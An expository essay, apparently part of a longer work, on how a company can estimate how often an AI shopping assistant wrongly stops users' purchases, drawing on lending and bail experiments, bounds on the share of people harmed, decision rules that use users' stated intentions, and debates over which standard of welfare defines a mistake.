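*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made very small loans in Spain. Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have rejected. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 accepted in the usual way.

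Monedo had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If the random sample was representative, these figures imply that roughly 73% to 84% of the rejected applicants would have been bad borrowers. The lender's scoring clearly worked, but the other 16% to 27% of the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

The random sample also let the researchers check statistical methods designed to work without one. They used each method to predict how well a credit model would rank all applicants by risk, then compared the prediction with the model's actual ranking score on the random sample. Testing the model only on accepted loans gave a typical error of 0.123, and reweighting those loans was no better, at 0.128. A method that filled in the rejected applicants' outcomes using existing scores had an error of 0.011.

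That last method, a form of imputation, worked well here, but Monedo could not have known this without the random sample. Another form, which assumed that every rejected applicant would default, did badly. Models trained this way had a ranking score of 0.668, against 0.798 for models that ignored rejected applicants. An assistant's owner who recorded every stopped purchase as regretted would make the same assumption.

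Repayment shows whether a loan was good for the lender, but not whether it was good for the borrower. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) studied both outcomes for loans in South Africa. The four-month loans had an annual interest rate of 200%, and many policymakers suspected such loans did borrowers more harm than good.

Loan officers first divided rejected applicants into the "egregiously" uncreditworthy and the marginally uncreditworthy. A computer then randomly displayed "approve" or "still reject" for some of the marginal applicants. The sample contained 787 people, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Small Consumer Loans for the Working Poor in South Africa*. The officers had a financial incentive to avoid risk, and they approved only 53% of the applicants assigned "approve".

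Karlan and Zinman compared everyone marked "approve" with everyone marked "still reject", whether or not the officer followed the marking. Comparing people who got loans with people who didn't would have brought back the selection problem, because the officers chose whom to approve. An independent firm interviewed both groups at home or at work six to twelve months later. People in the "approve" group were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to have gone hungry. They also showed more stress and depression, although J-PAL, a research network, reports that symptoms of depression fell among men. The loans appeared to be profitable for the lender, but less so than its ordinary loans.

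The experiment is good evidence that the lender's rejections harmed marginal applicants on average, but it provides no evidence about the people the officers excluded beforehand.

### Switching the feature off for random users

A company could switch its override feature off for randomly chosen users instead of releasing individual requests. The closest precedent is the Dane County bail experiment, which randomly varied whether the judge saw a risk score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) proves that random assignment shows the difference in errors between groups even when the total for each group stays unknown. The earlier comparison of two versions of an assistant used this result.

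Let Z = 1 if the judge sees the algorithm's advice and Z = 0 if not. Let D = 1 if the judge demands cash bail and D = 0 if the judge releases the defendant without it. Let Y(0) = 0 if the defendant would behave well after release without bail. Demanding cash bail from such a person is the error that corresponds to a wrongful override. Random assignment means that both groups contain the same proportion of people who would behave well, so

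P(D = 1, Y(0) = 0 | Z = 1) − P(D = 1, Y(0) = 0 | Z = 0)
= P(D = 0, Y(0) = 0 | Z = 0) − P(D = 0, Y(0) = 0 | Z = 1).

The court can observe both probabilities on the second line but neither on the first. If the advice raises the share of defendants who are released and behave well by 3 percentage points, it must also reduce unnecessary bail by 3 points. This assumes that the advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which would fail if a judge told a defendant about the score. It also assumes that advice in one case doesn't influence the next, so the researchers used only first arrests.

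The judge's decisions matched the algorithm's advice in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and about 76% when the judge had. But seeing the advice did not significantly change the error rate. No group in the experiment had the algorithm decide alone, so the researchers could only calculate bounds for such a system, but these were narrow enough to show that it would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. These results come from interim data, but they are consistent with *Man and Machine*, a 2026 review that found that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

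An assistant's owner could learn more than the court did, because one of its groups would have no overrides at all. Suppose each group attempts 1,000,000 purchases:

| | Overrides on | Overrides off |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 50,000 | 0 |
| Let through and regretted | 19,000 | 39,000 |
| Let through and not regretted | 931,000 | 961,000 |

Both groups should contain about the same number of purchases that users would be glad of, so the 30,000 missing from the first group are the wrongful overrides. This gives the total number of wrongful overrides, not just the difference between two policies.

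Comparing only these totals is inefficient. Matching the precision of 500 random releases would require about 85,000 attempts in each group, and the second group would include over 4,000 purchases that the policy would have stopped. The company can do better by scoring the second group's purchases without acting on the scores, then examining only those above the threshold.

The main advantage of randomising by user is that it also captures the effect on users who leave or stop asking for certain things, which the log does not record. If the company follows everyone in both groups for several months, including those who leave, it can measure the whole policy's effect on their satisfaction.

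The assistant could also warn users instead of stopping them, leaving the final decision to them. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) treats an algorithm's advice as an instrumental variable, as earlier bail studies treated the identity of the judge. Suppose 2,000 people are about to make a risky purchase, and the assistant warns a random 1,000 of them. Of the 1,000 who get no warning, 900 buy and 360 regret it. Of the 1,000 who are warned, 600 buy and 180 regret it. The warning deterred 300 people, and 180 of them (60%) would have regretted buying.

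This calculation assumes that the warning never makes anyone more likely to buy, which would be false if some users bought out of defiance. It also assumes that a warning doesn't change how people feel about a purchase they make anyway. The 60% applies only to people whom a warning can deter, and a hard block would stop everyone else too.

### Consent and the fairness of a lottery

Randomised release deliberately allows what the policy predicts will be mistakes. In medicine, the usual justification for a randomised trial is equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. A company might object that it has no such uncertainty about the purchases it stops, but its confidence rests on scores it has never tested above the threshold. Equipoise is easier to defend for a purchase that scores 41% than for one that scores 95%. It can also end during the trial. If the first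 500 releases show that most overrides are wrongful, the company should change the policy instead of continuing the random releases.

Consent is less of a problem than in many trials, because the people affected get what they asked for and everyone else is treated as before. But a user who relies on the assistant to stop bad purchases hasn't agreed to let it deliberately allow some of them. Karlan and Zinman's lender told neither group that chance had affected its decisions. An assistant could ask users for consent in advance. For medical trials, the NIH Collaboratory, an American programme that supports research in ordinary healthcare, suggests telling patients that nobody knows which option is better and asking whether they would help find out.

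Asking users to volunteer may skew the results, because volunteers may differ from other users. Suppose volunteers account for 15,000 of the 50,000 stopped purchases, and 60% of their overrides prove wrongful. That is 9,000 wrongful overrides, but without assumptions about the other 35,000, the total could be anywhere from 9,000 to 44,000. The company also can't notify volunteers at the moment it releases a purchase, because the notice would act as a warning.

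Many people may dislike the idea even if they would accept either policy. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies, with 5,873 participants and covering nine subject areas, in which people often approved of introducing an untested policy for everyone but disapproved of a randomised experiment comparing two such policies.

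Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) argued in *Experimentation Aversion* that the statistical analysis was flawed. When they corrected it, the effect disappeared in all seven scenarios they tested. In their own research, people disliked an experiment no more than they disliked the worse of its two policies.

Averages could mislead here. Suppose 30% of users object only to stopping risky purchases and another 30% object only to letting them through. Each policy then has the support of 70% of users, but 60% will find something to object to in an experiment that includes both, because they object to one of the policies rather than to the experiment itself.

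Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) responded with *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, which reports five studies that asked the same people about the policies and the experiment. They concluded that some people do object to an experiment while approving of both policies in it. The disagreement affects what a company should do about complaints. Explaining the experiment better might help if users object to the experiment itself, but it won't help if they object to one of the policies.

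Supporters of experiments reply that companies also impose untested policies on people. The journalist Jesse Singal asks why it would be acceptable to impose a policy on everyone but not on half of them. In slides about the findings, Meyer (2019) argues that organisations with captive audiences often have an ethical obligation to test their own policies. She told the magazine Nautilus, in *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, that policy otherwise depends on the intuitions of whoever is in charge.

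This reply is convincing for the shopping assistant. Its owner already applies a policy with unknown effects to 50,000 purchases, and it wouldn't be unusual for a shop to let all of them through. But the reply works only if both policies would be acceptable for everyone. If it would be wrong to let all requests of a certain kind through, it would still be wrong to let through 1% of them chosen by lottery.

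### Overrides that should never be released at random

By that standard, a company should never randomly release requests that could give serious help to someone building a biological weapon or attacking other people's computers, because the potential victims haven't consented to the risk, even if the user may have. It also shouldn't randomly withhold protection from people who seem suicidal, or from children, who can't give adequate consent. The same applies to irreversible decisions with grave consequences, such as stopping an essential medicine, because the company can't undo an injury the way it can refund an unwanted camera.

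Randomised release would also reveal little about the rarest and worst outcomes. If 500 releases led to no disasters, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 300 disasters among 50,000 requests. The company would need about 300,000 releases without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 100,000. It would also have to know what users did with the answers, which it seldom does.

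These exclusions don't have to cover everything a classifier flags. Like the South African loan officers, reviewers could first remove the requests that are too dangerous to release, and the company could run its lottery among the rest. If a biology classifier blocks both virology and everyday questions about symptoms, the company could test it on the everyday questions, though the results wouldn't apply to virology.

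If a company can't release a blocked request, it can still have the stronger model answer it without sending the answer to the user, then ask vetted experts whether the answer would have been dangerous and how much better it was than the fallback's. This review would show what the user missed, but not what they would have done with it. Experts can also write test requests whose purpose they know, which would show how often the policy blocks harmless work that resembles dangerous work.

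The company can still choose at random between two safe responses, such as a plain refusal and a fallback, and compare how users fare afterwards. That would help it make its overrides less burdensome for users, even if it never learned how many were wrongful. The company could also give researchers whose identity and work it has checked access to the blocked help, and follow what they do with it. Their results would show how much useful work the policy had been blocking for people like them, but not how often an unverified user with the same request would have caused harm.

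## Can the data show which users were wrongly overridden?

Randomised release can show roughly how many of a company's overrides were wrongful, but not which ones. When our shopping assistant let 500 purchases through by lottery, the results implied that about 60% of its overrides were wrongful. The company knows how each of those 500 purchases turned out. For each of the other 49,500 users, whom the assistant stopped as usual, it can estimate only a 60% chance that the override was wrongful, whether the user was saved from a foolish purchase or denied a sensible one.

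Even the 60% figure depends on using regret as the standard. That standard assumes that everyone whose purchase was stopped is equally well off, so it counts an override as wrongful whenever the user would have been glad of the item. But some users are happy without the item, while others mind a great deal. To account for this, the company would need to know both potential outcomes for each user, with the purchase and without it, and no experiment can reveal both.

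### The fraction negatively affected

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, examines how much an experiment can reveal about such people. The *fraction negatively affected* is the share of people whom a change makes worse off than they would otherwise have been. Let Y(0) = 1 if a user would be satisfied three months after the assistant let the purchase through, and Y(1) = 1 if they would be satisfied three months after it stopped the purchase. Both are 0 for a dissatisfied user. The fraction whom overrides make worse off is then

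P(Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0).

An average effect doesn't reveal the fraction of users made worse off, because gains and losses cancel out. Kallus gives the example of a website where half of users click under the old design and half click under a new one. The new design may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped everyone who used to click from clicking and led everyone else to click. In the second case, it made half of all users worse off.

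Kallus proves that the data determine the fraction exactly only if, among people with the same recorded facts, everyone would have the same outcome under at least one of the two options. The regret standard meets a version of this condition by definition, since it counts all stopped users as equally well off. Satisfaction almost never meets it. When the condition isn't met, an experiment can only put bounds on the fraction, however many people take part.

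Suppose the company runs a trial on purchases that score above its threshold, and 60% of users are satisfied when the assistant lets the purchase through and 70% when it stops it. On average, overriding is better by 10 percentage points. A user whom the override made worse off must be one of the 60% who would be satisfied if let through, and also one of the 30% who would be dissatisfied if stopped. So at most 30% of users can be worse off. In general, if p₀ and p₁ are the shares satisfied when let through and when stopped, the fraction lies between

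max(p₀ − p₁, 0) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁),

which here is between 0% and 30%. The table shows three of the many populations that would produce exactly the same trial results.

| | Satisfied either way | Satisfied only if let through | Satisfied only if stopped | Dissatisfied either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest people worse off | 60% | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| The two outcomes are unrelated | 42% | 18% | 28% | 12% |
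| Most people worse off | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0% |

In the first population, the policy helps one user in ten and harms nobody. In the last, it harms 15,000 of the 50,000 users.

### What the user's answer adds

Bounds become narrower if the company can divide people into groups that respond differently. Suppose the assistant asks every user in the trial "do you still want this?" before the lottery decides what happens. Half say yes and half say no. As before, every purchase the assistant lets through is completed, so some people who say no receive the item anyway. (A real trial would need their consent to this in advance.)

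| Answer | Satisfied if let through | Satisfied if stopped | Worse off because of the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 90% | 80% | 10% to 20% |
| No | 30% | 60% | 0% to 30% |
| All users | 60% | 70% | 5% to 25% |

The averages for all users are unchanged, but the range has narrowed from 0–30% to 5–25%. The lower end matters most, because the company can no longer suppose that its policy harms nobody. Stopping people who say yes reduces the share of them who are satisfied from 90% to 80%, so it must make at least 10% of them worse off, which is 5% of all users.

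Kallus obtained a similar result from an experiment with unemployed people in France, who received either standard benefits or counselling from a public or a private provider. Moving people from private to public counselling would slightly increase the average chance of finding work within six months, so a government might make the change to save money. The lower bound on the fraction made worse off was zero when calculated without any facts about the participants, but rose above zero when facts recorded before the programme were included, even after allowing for sampling error. Some people would therefore have found a job with the private provider but not with the public one.

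Kallus cautions that it can still be hard to tell who these people are, and suggests starting with groups for whom the average effect is negative. In the shopping example, that means the people who said yes. Their answer also helps the company judge individual complaints. Without it, the chance that a user who was stopped and is now dissatisfied would have been satisfied with the purchase could be anything from 0% to 100%. If they said yes, the chance is at least 50%, because 20% of people like them are dissatisfied when stopped and the override accounts for at least half of those. If they said no, it is at most 75%. The company might reasonably apologise to a user who said yes, but it still can't be sure that it wronged them.

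Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, distinguish this backward-looking question, whether a decision caused a particular bad outcome, from the forward-looking question of how many people a policy will make worse off. They also show that a total can hide harms that happen to be offset by benefits. Suppose half of the stopped users are worse off without the item but spend the money on something that makes up for it. The other half are better off without the item but waste the money on something else. Nobody ends up worse off overall, so a company that looked only at the total would miss the chance to help either group.

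### Decision rules that use the intended choice

The answer to "do you still want this?" is useful because users know things the log doesn't, such as how long they have wanted the item. It is evidence of the intended choice. Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, show how to use the intended choice as an input to the decision. ("Regime" is the statistical term for a decision rule.)

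A conventional optimal regime takes the action with the better average outcome among people who share the same recorded facts. In the trial above, it stops everyone, and 70% are satisfied. A *superoptimal* regime does the same among people who share both the recorded facts and the intended choice. In the trial, it lets through those who say yes and stops those who say no, and (90% + 60%)/2 = 75% are satisfied.

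Following the user isn't always best. For each set of recorded facts, a superoptimal regime uses one of three rules: follow the algorithm, follow the user's intention, or do the opposite of that intention. The figures below are invented, and half of the users in each row intend to buy.

| Kind of purchase | Intend to buy: satisfied with it / without it | Don't intend to buy: satisfied with it / without it | Best instruction |
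|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 90% / 80% | 30% / 60% | Follow the user |
| Gambling credits | 40% / 70% | 20% / 70% | Stop everyone |
| Annual gym memberships | 40% / 60% | 60% / 50% | Do the opposite |

If the three kinds are equally common, 58% of users are satisfied when they make their own choices. Stopping every purchase, the best rule that ignores intentions, satisfies 65%, and the superoptimal regime satisfies 68%. But an assistant can't reasonably buy gym memberships for people who don't want them. If it can only stop purchases, it can satisfy at most 67%.

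Stensrud and colleagues illustrate the third instruction, which may seem perverse, with a historical example. Doctors sent women to elite teaching hospitals when they expected complications, but the nineteenth-century physician Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that these women were dying more often of puerperal fever. Physicians there often came straight from autopsies without washing their hands, so many of the women would have been safer elsewhere. When the best rule is to do the opposite of what people intend, their way of deciding may be badly flawed.

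A superoptimal regime is guaranteed to do at least as well on average as both the conventional optimal regime and people's own choices. It can match the conventional regime by ignoring the one extra fact it has, which is what the person intends to do, and it can match people's own choices by always following that intention. Even when it comes from a perfect experiment, a conventional regime can do worse than leaving people alone, as it does with furniture.

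If people know nothing relevant beyond what is on record, the conventional and superoptimal regimes are the same. A company can therefore test whether its users have useful private knowledge by checking whether asking them improves outcomes.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- People's stated intentions match what they would really have done.
- An action has the same effect whether the person chose it or the rule imposed it.
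- The company can work out the average outcome of each action among people with the same recorded facts, and some of those people would choose each action.
- People will go on forming their intentions as they did when the company collected its data.

The company must also estimate the regime from limited data, so the estimated regime may do worse than the true one. *Improved bounds and inference on optimal regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2025) extends the approach to cases where the data can only bound an action's effect.

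Even a regime that meets every condition is best only on average. The rule that satisfies 75% of users in the trial could still give up to 20% of users the worse of the two responses, according to Kallus's bounds. This includes up to 10% of those who say yes and up to 30% of those who say no. The regime improves the policy but does not identify these users.

### Following the user first, and intervening later

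An assistant usually deals with the same person many times, and its earlier decisions can affect what the person wants and what they bother to say. In September 2026, Laurendeau and colleagues proposed *initiation regimes* for such sequences of decisions. Under these regimes, the person makes their own choices until intervening is expected to do better, and an algorithm then makes the remaining decisions. The timing of the switch depends on each person's recorded history and their choices so far.

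A shopping assistant might let a new user buy freely for three months and record what they bought and how they felt about it. If the record showed that they were nearly always happy with furniture but rarely with gadgets bought late at night, the assistant could begin to stop those gadget purchases. It might never intervene with another user.

An initiation regime that never switches control to the algorithm leaves people alone, and one that switches at the first decision can match the conventional regime. The best initiation regime therefore does at least as well on average as either. A regime that used the person's intention at every step could do better still, but it would require asking people what they intended even after the algorithm had taken control, when their answers are hardest to obtain. An initiation regime requires their intentions only until it first intervenes.

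Laurendeau and colleagues describe a similar approach in a 1998 trial by Poller and colleagues, which tested software that chose doses of blood-thinning drugs. For 79% of the patients assigned to the software, physicians set the dose for the first three weeks, until the software had enough history for them to trust it. Patients in this group had better-controlled clotting than those whom physicians treated throughout. The trial didn't include a group that the software treated from the first day, so it can't show whether the physicians' three weeks helped.

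To find the best time to switch in a sequence of decisions, a company would have to let everyone choose freely and, at each stage, move a random share of them into a trial that assigns their remaining decisions by chance. For a single decision, it could combine an ordinary trial with records of people choosing freely. Laurendeau and colleagues prove that this isn't enough for a sequence, because the ordinary trial doesn't show what happens to people who first make their own choices and then lose control. With four yes-or-no decisions and no other facts about the person, the staged experiment requires 31 different treatment sequences, compared with 16 in a conventional trial.

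The numerical evidence so far comes from simulations. In one, based on the treatment of chronic back pain, the average score was 9.80 when physicians decided, 9.88 under the conventional regime and 10.10 under the initiation regime. Higher scores are better, and the simulated scores can exceed the real scale's maximum of 10. When the researchers changed how hidden facts about patients influenced the effects of treatment, the scores were 8.64, 10.55 and 11.23. The benefit of the regimes therefore depends on how much people know that isn't in the records, and nobody has measured that for users of an AI assistant.

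The regime also has drawbacks for overrides. It leaves new users unprotected at first, so it is unsuitable where one mistake could be disastrous. Once it has intervened, the user doesn't regain control for the rest of the period, even if their circumstances change. A company could start a new period every few months, but the guarantee covers only one period at a time.

### Ways of recording the intended choice

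The simplest way to learn someone's intention is to ask just before deciding, as Stensrud and colleagues suggest for doctors who are considering intensive care. The earlier warning from Laurendeau and colleagues applies here, because a shopper who can't carry out a choice has little reason to think about it and may click whatever dismisses the question.

Patient preference trials offer a partial solution. Researchers ask participants which treatment they prefer, then randomly assign them to one treatment, the other, or whichever they said they preferred. Participants have a reason to take the question seriously because their answer sometimes decides their treatment. An assistant could likewise tell users that their answer will decide the outcome one time in 20. It would also have to ask some users whose purchases it did not intend to stop, so that the question would not serve as a warning.

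If users' answers always decide whether they are let through, people may start to answer strategically. Suppose half of the users who would have said no learn to say yes, so that they can still go ahead if they want to. Now 75% say yes, and only 70% of those are satisfied when let through, compared with 73% when stopped. If the company kept letting through everyone who said yes, it would satisfy 67.5% of users, fewer than the 70% it could satisfy by stopping everyone. The guarantee fails because stated intentions no longer mean what they did in the data. Stensrud and colleagues suggest asking people what they would have intended had they not known about the earlier results, but a shopper who wants to get past the assistant has no reason to cooperate.

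A company could avoid asking users what they intend by giving advice for each possible intention. The assistant might tell a shopper, "If you were about to buy this, people in your position are usually glad they did." The shopper benefits from the analysis without disclosing anything. But the shopper makes the final decision, so the formal guarantee no longer applies.

In a second method, the assistant holds a risky purchase for 24 hours, and the user can release it at any time by confirming. Confirming has consequences, so it is better evidence than a survey answer. The company also sees how the confirmed purchases turn out, which it can't do with a hard block. But a delay changes the choice it is meant to record. If 700 of 1,000 users confirm, the other 300 may have changed their minds, forgotten, or bought the item elsewhere.

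A random comparison group without the delay would help. If 900 of 1,000 users in that group buy, the delay prevented about 200 purchases, assuming it never made anyone more likely to buy. About 100 of the 300 people who failed to confirm would not have bought even without the delay, but the company still can't tell which ones.

The third method is to run the policy silently. The company scores each request but lets everything through, as it would for users whose overrides it had switched off at random. Users have no overrides to anticipate or get around, so they do what they intended, and the company sees how it turns out. But it can't see how the same people would have fared if stopped.

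That information can come from a second random group, where the policy acts as usual. Suppose this time that the assistant leaves the final click to the user. In the silent group, half of the users with risky purchases go on to buy, and 90% of them are satisfied. The other half abandon the purchase, and 60% of them are satisfied. In the second group, the assistant stops every risky purchase, and 70% of users are satisfied. The company can then reason as follows:

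1. About half of the second group would have abandoned the purchase anyway.
2. If being stopped makes no difference to them, 60% of them are satisfied, which accounts for 30 of the 70 percentage points.
3. The other 40 points must come from the half who would have bought, so 80% of them are satisfied.
4. Stopping people who would have bought therefore reduces the share who are satisfied from 90% to 80%.

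Stensrud and colleagues use the same subtraction. It gives the figures for users who said yes in the earlier trial, without anyone having to state an intention or receive an unwanted item, but it depends heavily on the second step. If being stopped annoyed the people who were going to abandon the purchase, and only 50% of them were satisfied, they would account for 25 points. The would-be buyers would account for the remaining 45, so 90% of them would have been satisfied, and stopping them would have had no average effect.

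How well overrides compare also depends on what "letting through" means. In the silent group, where users have the final click, 75% are satisfied, compared with 70% when the assistant stops everything. In the earlier trial, the assistant completed every purchase it let through, and only 60% of users were satisfied. Overrides did better than automatic buying because they stopped purchases that users would have abandoned themselves.

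Silent running is the best of the three methods where the company can safely use it, because it records real choices under ordinary conditions. But it doesn't reveal any individual's intention once the policy is acting, so an assistant that takes intention into account in each decision has to ask or delay.

### Should individual harm guide decisions?

The fraction negatively affected concerns harm that nobody can observe in any individual, and some statisticians think it should play no part in decisions. In 2023, Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn argued for making decisions without such counterfactuals. Sarvet and Stensrud report that Dawid and Senn showed the fraction can be known exactly only in very unusual circumstances, such as when everyone given a certain treatment would die. Dawid also objected that a category like "people whom the treatment would harm" is useless if no fact available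 beforehand shows who belongs to it.

By contrast, the computer scientists Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl called a counterfactual approach vital for effective decisions. They pointed to the invented drug described earlier, which lowered the average death rate among men. The trial alone couldn't show that the drug harmed anyone. When they added data on what men chose for themselves, they could calculate that 21% of all men would die if they took the drug but live if they didn't.

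Sarvet and Stensrud replied that an ordinary comparison of averages finds the same harm, and shows who is at risk, once the analyst divides the men by intended choice. They proved that if an analyst can properly combine a trial with data on free choices, a counterfactual analysis detects harm exactly when the average effect is harmful in at least one of these intended-choice groups. Likewise, in the shopping example, the 5% of users who must be worse off all come from the group that said yes.

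This result shows that a company can detect harm without counterfactuals, but not how much weight the harm deserves. A company might think blocking a good purchase is worse than failing to prevent a bad one, just as doctors think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. To act on that view, it has to take into account both potential outcomes for the same person.

Critics have argued that such preferences are incoherent. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil gave the example of choosing between two guns in Russian roulette, one that kills with probability 1/6 and another that kills with probability 1/7. Suppose someone values a life saved by choosing the second gun half as much as a life saved by choosing the first. If the two guns' outcomes are independent, the probability that choosing the first saves a life the second would have taken is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. The probability that choosing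 the second saves a life the first would have taken is 6/7 × 1/6 = 6/42, which counts as only 3/42. The person should therefore choose the more dangerous gun, which is absurd.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) answer in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* that the weights are absurd for roulette but may be reasonable elsewhere. With the same numbers, cash bail would prevent the rearrest of about 14% of defendants and cause the rearrest of about 12%. A judge might well release defendants instead, reasoning that harm the state inflicts is worse than harm it fails to prevent.

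They also prove that these preferences can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, which von Neumann and Morgenstern set out in 1944. One of these is transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The axioms hold if the preferences are about complete descriptions of what did happen and what would have happened, but they can fail if the preferences are about actual outcomes alone. Koch and colleagues explain the critics' examples by this failure.

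People's behaviour suggests that many care about how the option they rejected would have turned out. In experiments by Kahneman and Tversky, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. When the experimenters divided both chances by four, most preferred the 20% chance of $4,000 to the 25% chance of $3,000. No fixed values for the two sums can explain both choices, but a dislike of seeing the rejected option turn out better can.

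The axiomatic defence shows that a company can consistently give extra weight to the users it makes worse off, but it doesn't show that the company should, or make the necessary facts observable. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that data can determine a policy's expected value in every population only if the value is a sum of separate terms for each potential outcome. When there are two options, such as stopping a purchase and letting it through, any such sum ranks policies in the same order as some ordinary measure that ignores counterfactuals. So if the extra weight on harm would change the company's ranking of policies in a way no ordinary measure could, the company can only use data to put bounds on a policy's expected value.

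Suppose the company gives twice as much weight to a user made worse off as to a user made better off. In the original trial, between 0% and 30% of users were worse off, and the share who were better off was 10 points higher, whatever the exact figure. Stopping everyone is therefore worth between −20 and +10 points, so the trial can't show whether the company should do it.

Dividing users by their answers removes the uncertainty. Among those who say yes, more people lose than gain from being stopped, so the assistant should let them through however much weight the company gives to harm. Among those who say no, people who gain outnumber those who lose by 30 percentage points, and at most 30% lose. If the company gives harm double weight, stopping this group is therefore at worst neutral, and both sides of the dispute would adopt the same policy. With triple weight, the value of stopping them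 could be anywhere from +30 points to −30, and the disagreement would return.

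## By whose judgement was an override a mistake?

A company that knew both potential outcomes for every user would still have to decide which was better. The running example has provisionally used regret as the standard of error, but an override that is useful by that standard can be wrongful by another.

### One stopped purchase, four verdicts

Suppose our invented shopping assistant stops a user from buying a $1,200 digital piano at midnight. Suppose also that we have a complete account of the user's next year both with the piano and without it, which no experiment could provide.

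| Standard | What the account contains | The override was |
|---|---|---|
| The user's choice at the time | The user understood the price and wanted to buy | Wrongful |
| The user's considered preference | Earlier that week, after going through their budget, the user had decided to buy nothing expensive until they had paid off a credit card | Useful |
| The user's later endorsement | After three months without the piano, the user is glad the assistant stepped in. After three months with it, they would have been glad they bought it | Useful if we ask the user without the piano, wrongful if we ask the user with it |
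| An outside measure of welfare, here debt | After a year, the user would have owed $900 more with the piano | Useful |

No facts are missing here, but we still can't say whether the override was a mistake until we choose a standard.

Error rates depend on the standard in the same way, so different counts of wrongful overrides could all be correct. Users in the running example complete every purchase the assistant lets through, so if the standard is what users chose at the time, all 50,000 overrides were wrongful. If the standard is regret, the estimate from the random releases is about 30,000. A lender that looked only at debt might count 5,000.

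### What people do and what they want

The user's choice at the time is the easiest standard to apply because the log already contains every attempted purchase, although some users would not have completed theirs. This standard assumes that people's choices show what they want, which economists call revealed preference. But it leaves almost no room for protecting users from themselves. The assistant could be right to stop a purchase only if the user had misunderstood it, for example by ordering two pianos when they meant to order one.

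Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how people's behaviour can be a misleading guide to what they want. A party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. A host who goes only by the guest's behaviour will refill the bowl in both cases.

They model a social media user as having two selves. An impulsive self moves on to the next post whenever the last one was tempting, and a forward-looking self decides the rest of the time. Let q be the probability, after each post, that the forward-looking self still wants another, and let p be the probability that a post tempts the impulsive self. On average, the user wants to see 1/(1 − q) posts but actually sees

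1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

If q = 0.9 and p = 0.8, the user on average wants 10 posts and sees 14. But an average of 14 also fits a user who wants all 14 (p = 0) and one who wants only 2 (q = 0.5 and p = 12/13). A platform that knows only the average length of a visit can't tell these users apart.

The platform could get other helpful evidence by asking users how long they had meant to stay, or by inserting a break and seeing who leaves. But Kleinberg and colleagues caution that interpreting such changes requires some prior idea of how a design affects people, and that the conclusions "cannot be inferred from data alone". They also treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the real ones, which is a choice of standard.

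### Considered preferences

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein adopted a related standard in *Nudge* (2008), their book about steering people's choices without restricting them. They wanted to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein explains in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) that this standard works well for people with clear goals, such as a man with heart disease who forgets his medicine and is glad of a reminder. It also works for people who know they lack self-control. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control problem, 70% said yes.

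Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, replied that this question set a very low bar, since it covered any issue, large or small, in any area of life. He suggested looking instead at how many people use tools to restrain themselves. A British betting company with 2.7 million online customers offered a "panic button" that let gamblers lock themselves out of their accounts, and they used it about 3,000 times a week. That is about 0.1% of customers a week, or nearly 6% a year if nobody used it twice.

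Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, also trust actions more than statements, because people can say they want to save more without giving anything up. If a worker who often drinks away his wages takes a different route home to avoid the bar, that is better evidence that he wants to stop than his saying so. For our assistant, the best evidence of a considered preference might therefore be a spending limit the user set in advance. If a user has set no limit, the company can't tell whether they don't want one or never thought of it.

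Sugden's deeper objection is that there may be no considered preference to find. As he reads Thaler and Sunstein, they assume that everyone has stable underlying preferences, which they would act on if they had full information and made no errors. He calls this assumption "psychologically ungrounded". Our user might want the piano when the shop quotes $50 a month for two years, but not when it quotes the same total as $1,200. There may be no reason to call one of these reactions the true preference and the other a bias.

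*Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Sunstein, 2020) describes growing research on how to reconcile deference to people's choices with evidence that they make errors. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a standard that doesn't rely on hidden preferences. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. An analyst may exclude choices the person made while misunderstanding the options. If our user understood both prices but would buy at only one of them, we can't use this standard to determine whether the override was a mistake.

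To apply it, the company would have to see the same person face the same choice in several forms. That is feasible for groceries but rarely for pianos, which few people buy more than once.

### Approval after the event

The main argument for relying on later endorsement is that a user who looks back on a purchase knows more than they did when they made it. But the user's answer can depend on when the company asks. In *Repenting Hyperopia*, Keinan and Kivetz (2006) found that soon after a choice, people are more likely to regret having indulged themselves, but as time passes they are more likely to regret having resisted temptation. They explain that guilt fades, while the feeling of having missed out persists or grows. They accept that people may regret ruinous habits, such as compulsive buying, for a long time.

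In one of their results, described in Harvard Magazine's *The Poor Payoff of Pleasure Postponed* (2009), college students thought they had relaxed too much during their most recent winter break but worked too much during the previous year's. A company that asks about the piano after a week might therefore record a regretted purchase, while one that waits five years might not.

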